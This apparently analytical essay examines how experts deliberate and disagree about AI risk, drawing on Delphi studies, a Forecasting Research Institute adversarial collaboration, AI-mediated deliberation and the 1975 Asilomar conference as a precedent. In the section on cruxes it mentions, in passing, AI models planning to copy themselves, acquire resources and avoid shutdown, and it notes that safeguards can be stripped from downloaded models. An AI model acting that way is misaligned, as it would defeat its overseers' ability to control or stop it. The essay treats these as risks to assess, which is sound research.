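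Thorough studies of this kind are slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one in which each expert gave 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario, with bounds and written reasons for each. The process took weeks or months. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to the cost of such studies and to a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the area at risk. Biological risks are even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of records, but experts on AI-assisted biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It therefore recommends training participants in calibration and bringing out their disagreements in a structured way.

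The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. They judged 24 risks, but rated most aspects of a risk only if they knew the subject, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" measures. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

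On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% without new measures and 12% with "pragmatic" ones. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so two experts who both said 20% may have had very different events in mind. The researchers also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies.

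The experts used a five-point scale to rate who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median, and most to be on the median itself. For most risks, the experts reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear a high responsibility for dealing with them. They agreed much less often about intermediate cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable".

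Saeri and colleagues did not define what would count as consensus on the probabilities, and after three rounds the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The researchers write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest trying adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Within three months, the large international panel agreed on who should act, but not on how great the danger is. Every expert received the feedback, so it is unclear how much of the agreement existed from the start. The researchers also didn't ask the experts which measures would work, let alone which would be enough for AI development to continue.

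### An invented panel on a safety threshold

To see how IDEA could handle that question, suppose a draft treaty lets a company release a new model if skilled testers attack it for 3,000 hours without getting usable help with a biological weapon. Six experts must judge whether this threshold is enough. The people and the numbers below are invented.

The organisers ask the expert how likely it is that, if a model passes the test, somebody will get such help from it within a year of its release. They also ask for the highest probability that the expert would accept, which is a question about tolerable risk rather than belief.

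| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | Highest acceptable | Is the threshold enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 10% | Yes |
| Chen | 8% | 10% | 5% | No |
| Dana | 60% | 8% | 10% | Yes |
| Emil | 70% | 12% | 5% | No |
| Farah | 30% | 30% | 1% | No |

The first estimates range from 3% to 70%, with a median of 19%. From the written reasons, the facilitator realises that the experts seem to disagree about the test at least partly because they mean different things by "release". Dana and Emil thought the company would publish the model for anyone to download, and Emil writes that anybody can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The other four, including Ana, thought the company would keep the model on its own computers and let people use it over the internet. Ana writes that the company can block attackers as it discovers them.

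The facilitator splits the question in two. For downloadable models, all six experts put the probability above 50%, which is more than any of them would accept, so they reject the threshold for such models. For models that stay on the company's computers, they give the second estimates in the table. The range has shrunk from 67 percentage points to 26, and the median is 9%. The estimates converged mostly because Dana and Emil are now answering a different question, not because either changed their mind about the danger.

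Farah has a real objection, which is that people keep inventing new attacks after a model's release, and a test before release can't cover those. Ana and Chen raise their estimates slightly, and Farah keeps hers.

The panel is now split three to three on whether the threshold is enough. Chen and Dana hold almost the same belief, at 10% and 8%, but reach opposite verdicts because Dana tolerates twice as much risk. Farah wants testing to continue after release, with a duty to withdraw the model if somebody breaks it, while Chen and Emil would accept a test ten times as long. The report should include the whole table and the reasons for dissent, because a government with a limit of 10% could take a median of 9% on its own as approval, even though half the panel rejected the threshold.

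### AI as a mediator and as a panellist

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. The members vote on these and criticise the winner, and the system then revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

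*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the study involved 5,734 people in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. Tessler and colleagues report that these statements won more support than those by human mediators, and that the groups were less divided afterwards. These results show that opinions converged, but they can't show whether anyone's judgement improved, because a question like the voting age has no answer that researchers could check.

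A system that looks for the statement people will like best could be risky for experts writing a safety threshold, because vague wording is easier to endorse. All six invented experts might have endorsed "the threshold is adequate if companies release models responsibly" without anyone noticing that they disagreed about what a release is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues more generally that designing deliberation to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

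Later work has looked at whether people want such help and how to expand it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that a mediator can process thousands of opinions but doesn't save participants any reading or writing, and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

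*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests replacing the experts with panels of language models that estimate risks in the Delphi style. This would avoid the cost and scarcity of experts, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that models' estimates can favour well-documented situations and differ between models, and that they are hard to validate when nobody knows the right answer. Copies of the same model would probably also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate doesn't help weaker models correct their judgements, though stronger models may do better.

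Governments are also unlikely to trust a simulated panel if the model comes from a rival country or from a company whose threshold is under review. A less controversial use would be to have a model read the experts' first written reasons and point out words they seem to use in different senses. The facilitator could then check those words with the experts before the discussion starts.

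## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued it out?

In April and May 2023, eleven people who took the danger of AI very seriously and eleven who thought it tiny spent eight weeks arguing with each other. Before and after the project, its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The participants came to understand each other's arguments well but hardly changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The project is the most direct test so far of Finke's claim about dialogue, although the participants argued about the size of the risk rather than the conditions for continuing AI development.

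### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter, instead of running separate studies and criticising each other's in print, as they normally would. Each side must show it can describe the other's view fairly. Before seeing the data, both sides agree on which results would count against each view.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method and argued in 2003 that it would make science more cumulative. He had tried it in a dispute with Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, about a common mistake. Many people think that a woman in a story is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They wanted to know whether people still make this mistake when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

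For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said their beliefs had changed, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Usually both sides kept their theories but learned more about when each one holds. One participant said people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the typical experience is probably worse.

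Most participants found adversarial collaborations harder than ordinary projects, because opponents take a long time to agree on methods. AI may be able to help with this. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report on one such collaboration, about whether members of a minority stand out, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Psychologists can test that question in a laboratory, but nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked its participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their estimates.

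### The tournament that came first

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to get experts to persuade each other. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts in four stages. According to the institute, the rules encouraged participants to be accurate and to give reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

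The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, even though they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

Readers suggested several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant said that people wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, a longer discussion between better-prepared people should have brought the groups together.

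### Eight weeks of argument

For the 2023 project, the institute chose eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts on particular risks. The other eleven participants, who were concerned about the risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

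Every participant estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

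| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. The median concerned participant thought a catastrophe 250 times as likely as the median sceptic did at the start, and still about 170 times as likely at the end.

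Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians had begun to react. Another participant moved some probability from a catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Only the sixth gave a reason that sounds like it came from a debate, which was having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

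### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not understood each other, as the tournament's critics suspected. At the end, the institute asked everybody for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, and that the concerned group doubted anyone knew how to give an AI system safe goals.

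This makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. But a person can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

### How to score a crux

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen before 2030. If so, they should largely agree about the risk once they knew what had happened. The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising ones into questions. For each question, everybody estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers used these two answers to work out the chance of a catastrophe if the event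 did not happen.

A good crux has a reasonable chance of happening and would change a participant's risk estimate a lot if it did. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates must average 25%, because if she expected new evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now.

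The score measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove. A common measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 10, this gives 0.244 for 25% and zero for complete certainty. In the example, her uncertainty would fall to 0.101 if the event happened and rise to 0.264 if it didn't, so it would average about 0.232. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average.

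The median concerned participant's best crux would remove 5.3% of her uncertainty, and the median sceptic's would remove 9.5%. Some popular topics in the debate were useless as cruxes. For example, learning whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 would make no difference to the median person in either group.

A dialogue that made most sceptics ten times as worried would have to surprise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that she will later put it at 1% or more, because the average of her possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

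### The best shared crux

A crux can matter to two people without bringing their views closer together, so the organisers also scored each question by how much answering it would reduce disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the pairs, the answer to this question would narrow the disagreement most.

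Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael were a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

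Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding, and Yael thought 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22%. Weighting by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, about 5% less than the initial gap, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. So even the best shared crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

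Yael should not expect the gap to shrink, because if the chance of such a finding is 31.5%, as she believes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The expected gap shrinks only if Blake is right that the finding is less likely. In that case, several years will probably pass without it, and Yael will become less worried. People who disagree about AI risk would then converge mostly because they waited and nothing happened, and they could do that without a dialogue.

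The score may be low partly because 2030 is too early to reveal much about 2100. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. And nobody asked the participants what they would believe if several of the events happened together, which might change their views much more than any one event.

### Later dangers and different starting points

The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that shapes the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Yet both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

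Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting this delay of centuries. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. People might also build powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in life satisfaction.

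| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians, so the periods don't add up exactly.) Over a thousand years, the groups were only ten points apart. The gap was small partly because the question covered less extreme outcomes, but mainly because sceptics expected trouble later. A fixed five-year pause would probably seem too early to them. They might find it easier to accept a rule that applies only once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, because they could agree to it without agreeing on when that will happen.

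The groups disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group looked to what happened to other animals after humans arrived. Both believed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but to sceptics the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, and to the concerned group it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than them.

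One concerned participant noticed that each side multiplied a different list of probabilities. Many sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while many concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five steps and each step has a 60% chance, the first list gives about an 8% chance of extinction and the second gives about an 8% chance of survival. To make progress, the two sides would have to discuss which list describes the world better and whether the steps are independent, because more evidence about one step would not settle either question.

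Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not react to this. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster from the tournament put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. This is a problem for a treaty that lets development continue once experts agree, because agreement among experts whom worried people don't trust would not reassure them.

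### Agreeing on conditions without agreeing on probabilities

A government that wants to lift limits on AI needs everybody to accept the same conditions for doing so, even if they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. The cruxes give some idea of which conditions might work. The table below shows each group's median estimate of the risk by 2100, depending on whether an event happens by 2030. The median in each column may come from a different person.

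| Event | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptical, if it happens | Sceptical, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's chosen panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Researchers build a capable language model that provably never describes violence | 8% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
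| US government requires tests before release | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The score for cruxes gives little weight to unlikely events, so it can mislead someone choosing a condition for relaxing limits. That person should care about what people would believe once the condition was met. In the concerned group, a theoretical solution to alignment was among the five best cruxes for 2030, but it scored lower than a war between major powers, partly because the group gave the solution only a 5% chance. Yet no other event on the list would reassure the group as much as that solution.

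The first four events barely change the sceptics' estimates because those estimates are already low. Sceptics think AI is unlikely to kill everyone, without waiting for a solution to alignment. The two groups could therefore agree on a condition for continuing AI development without the sceptics becoming more worried, if the concerned group chose one that would reassure its members and the sceptics accepted the delay.

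Some sceptics might accept a considerable delay. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as they would to a 25% chance. The median sceptic put the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, compared with 32% in the concerned group. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them is an expected loss of nearly 50 million lives. The sceptics also cited caution about unlikely but extreme dangers much more often than the concerned group did as one of the best arguments for concern.

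The difficulty is deciding how much delay to accept. If limits stayed until researchers had a theoretical solution to alignment, both groups would expect them to last beyond 2030. The solution would cut a concerned participant's estimate of the risk from about 24% to 2%. A sceptic who considers the solution irrelevant might agree to wait one year for it, but not twenty. Even with the solution, the concerned participant's 2% would still be above the level that one sceptic called high.

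The two groups would find it easier to agree on when to stop. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, and only one sceptic said these abilities were unlikely to be very dangerous. The concerned group was less united, because some members would be glad that testers had found the abilities in time. Even so, both groups could probably agree that development should continue only if METR had not found these abilities. That condition would be far from sufficient for the concerned group, whose median estimate would still be 22.8% if it were met.

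People drafting a treaty should be careful with such figures. Most participants seem to have treated an event as evidence about the world, without estimating its effects. For example, they might have taken an enforced pause as a sign that AI had already frightened governments. The answers were also unstable. The concerned group's median if AI caused two large disasters, the second worse than the first, was initially 37%, when participants spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. Participants also expected particular new policies to change their estimates only modestly, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. In five years, the conditions an expert names today may no longer satisfy her, or weaker ones may be enough.

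It also matters who checks whether a condition holds. For a question about American AI policy, the institute planned to have a panel of forecasters settle doubtful cases, with each group recommending half the panel. A treaty could appoint its inspectors the same way, so neither side would have to trust inspectors chosen only by its opponents.

### How far the result goes

The sample was only 22 people, and the organisers picked them because they strongly disagreed. People with moderate views might be easier to persuade. The median AI researcher in the large 2023 survey put a similar risk at 5%, which falls between the ranges the organisers wanted for the sceptics and the concerned group.

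Few of the sceptics were technical experts. A machine learning researcher who doubts the danger might have raised objections that superforecasters didn't think of, or found it easier to discuss the details of alignment. Relying on Open Philanthropy's recommendations probably favoured people who share one community's way of thinking about AI. A dialogue between American and Chinese government advisers could go quite differently.

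The project's biggest weakness as a test of Finke's claim is that it had no control group that followed the same news without talking. If such a group had also moved from 25% to 20%, the dialogue would have added nothing, whereas if the news had pushed the group up to 30%, the dialogue would have been quite effective. News alone could plausibly have caused some convergence, since the two groups in the institute's later panel moved closer together without any organised discussion.

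The participants were also trying to find out why they disagreed, and had no decision to make. Negotiators who must produce a text by a deadline can trade one demand for another, or agree on a rule that both sides like for different reasons. An eight-week argument about a probability does not show how well such negotiations would work.

### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but one of the most dramatic already looks settled. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize Problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician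 just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the question's terms, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges whether AI found the key pieces of the solution. Alpöge's own account suggests that it did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

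The sceptics had given such a solution a 20% chance, and the concerned group only 10%. Neither group expected it to matter much. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one of these problems and 23.8% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. If they meant what they said in 2023, a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics should hardly change the debate. But they spent only about ten minutes on the question, and may feel differently now that it has happened.

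Another crux is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. Nate Soares, one of the five, was still arguing in March 2026 that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Unless he changes his mind, three of the other four would have to halve their estimates for the count to reach three.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. For instance, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and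 experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

This weakens the sceptics' case for expecting slow change and might bring forward their date of 2450. It is less relevant to whether powerful AI would be dangerous. A sceptic can admit that her forecast for mathematics was off by ten years and still think that an AI system would have no reason to kill anyone, or that people would stop it if it tried.

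### An evening at Harvard and a list of agreements

Soares also spoke for 13 minutes at the Harvard event on AI risk, whose audience had arrived already very worried. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then discussed the arguments with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, as Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

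The effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. The two groups had arrived with similar estimates, so the event moved their estimates apart. In the 2023 project, too, people who had already spent a lot of time on the question were hard to persuade. Soares was promoting a book on the danger and helped write the study, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to him. The study again had no control group.

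Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. People with very different estimates can therefore support the same general goal, though calling something a priority is much easier than accepting a particular limit on AI.

In November 2025, two teams with opposing views published a list of points on which they agree, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. One team had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The other had written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that argues AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The two teams agree, for example, that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and audits are useful, and that governments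 should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

They wrote this list without having to settle how likely a catastrophe is or when very powerful AI will arrive. Several of the points could become necessary conditions for continuing AI development. For instance, a treaty could require audits, and both teams would probably approve. But the list does not specify what an audit would have to find before a company could safely train a more powerful model, and the teams' different expectations about the future would matter again when answering that question.

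## Have scientists' discussions settled the terms for resuming risky research before?

In February 1975, more than a hundred biologists met in California to decide the conditions for resuming experiments they had agreed to stop. They voted on an answer after three and a half days. Their conference is probably the closest precedent for the quick agreement on sufficient conditions that Finke expects for AI. Scientists have also discussed how to police a nuclear test ban and when to resume paused research on bird flu, but those discussions had less lasting results.

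### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, they learned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that often lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that a modified strain could escape and spread antibiotic resistance, or even cause cancer. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk they feared.

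The signatories wanted the pause to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found "adequate methods" to stop the molecules from spreading. "Adequate" was as vague as it is in current proposals about AI. But the letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. So when the signatories called for the pause, they also arranged for a discussion and for somebody to act on its result. According to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), everybody observed the pause.

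The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the media. Most of the scientists did this kind of research or planned to. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, with what precautions. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they couldn't reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

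*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the NIH, describes a fairly chaotic debate. When one working group presented a long list of restrictions, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without them. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. A British epidemiologist asked which members of the group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little.

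Some people changed their position. The working group on animal viruses first proposed that most experiments go ahead under existing precautions for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, disagreed and wanted researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, the whole group signed an amended report that was closer to his view. If the organisers had only surveyed the group and reported the median, the result would not have reflected Lewis's objection.

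The discussion also produced a safer option. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, led a session on "biological containment", which means using bacteria and carriers that can't survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but several specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier on paper by morning. Cautious scientists could now accept an experiment while remaining just as worried about what an ordinary bacterium would do if it escaped. Requiring biological containment made agreement easier because researchers could see how to achieve it.

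On the third evening, lawyers told the participants they could be legally liable and predicted that government would want a say. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the participants had until noon to discuss it. Brenner asked them to vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. They kept arguing about which safeguards were appropriate until Berg called a vote on the whole draft. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, both of whom had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

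The deadline and the fear of outside regulation may have contributed as much to this result as the arguments did. Most participants also wanted to get back to work, which gave them a strong reason to compromise. The meeting might have gone differently if it had included more people who would have been happy to see the research end.

### Many small decisions instead of one

In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers admitted that participants might assess the risks differently. The participants still agreed on the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

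| Level | Intended for | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for some procedures |
| Moderate | Experiments that might create a significant danger to health or the environment | Gloves, lower air pressure inside, weakened organisms |
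| High | Experiments whose result could be severely dangerous | Air locks, showers, thoroughly tested weakened organisms |
| Deferred | Experiments too dangerous for any containment then available | None, because nobody should do them yet |

To see why this helped, suppose there are ten kinds of experiment and twenty scientists. Each scientist thinks one kind is too dangerous under ordinary precautions, and each kind worries two scientists. If they must allow all ten kinds or none, any scientist who refuses to accept the kind she fears has to vote against them all, so all twenty may vote no. If they vote on each kind separately, every kind passes by eighteen votes to two, but every scientist thinks the group has made one dangerous mistake. If they can set levels of containment, the two scientists worried about a kind can ask for a stricter laboratory, and the other eighteen may agree because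 this delays only a tenth of the work.

Each level served as a sufficient condition, since a researcher who used the right containment could go ahead. The organisers called the levels provisional, expected to revise them "upward or downward" with experience, and recommended regular meetings to reassess the risks. It is much easier to accept a condition as sufficient when it can be revised later. The organisers also asked individual researchers to take extra precautions where necessary.

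A treaty on AI could also grade systems and require stronger protections for more dangerous ones. But AI research is harder to grade than biology. A biologist can do a harmless experiment without doing a dangerous one, whereas a company that trains a general-purpose model to write software may also get a model that is good at breaking into computers. Negotiators could therefore grade the uses of a finished model more easily than the decision to train it. Grading also helps only if the strictest protections work. A laboratory with air locks can contain a known virus, but experts disagree about whether any controls could contain an AI system much more capable than its developers.

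### From principles to rules

The NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. The committee debated three versions, and a second committee, with consultants on law, ethics and consumer affairs, gave advice. The final guidelines were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar (NIH, 1976). The scientists settled the principle in less than four days, but the full rules came almost two years after the 1974 letter.

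The guidelines were not a law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only researchers with NIH support, and other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply. Local politicians and Congress were not satisfied. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on research at the city's universities, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law. The NIH director preferred guidelines partly because he could revise them more easily than a law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

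That proved useful. Experts at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, a possibility the participants at Asilomar had not had time to consider properly. In January 1979, the NIH relaxed the rules for experiments with *E. coli*, none of which had caused harm. By 1995, most experiments with recombinant DNA were unregulated.

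Researchers followed the terms set at Asilomar, and the authorities changed them in an orderly way. But the discussion didn't reveal how large the risk was. Berg and Singer write that the minority of scientists at Asilomar who thought there was no risk at all turned out to be right. The majority chose a rule that would work tolerably well whether or not they were right about the danger. Its containment measures might prevent an epidemic if the danger was real, and would slow research for a few years if it wasn't.

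### What Asilomar left out

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People, whose authors included molecular biologists. They did not believe that scientists could regulate this research wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and "were making it in private". (Journalists were in the room, but they had agreed to publish nothing until the end.)

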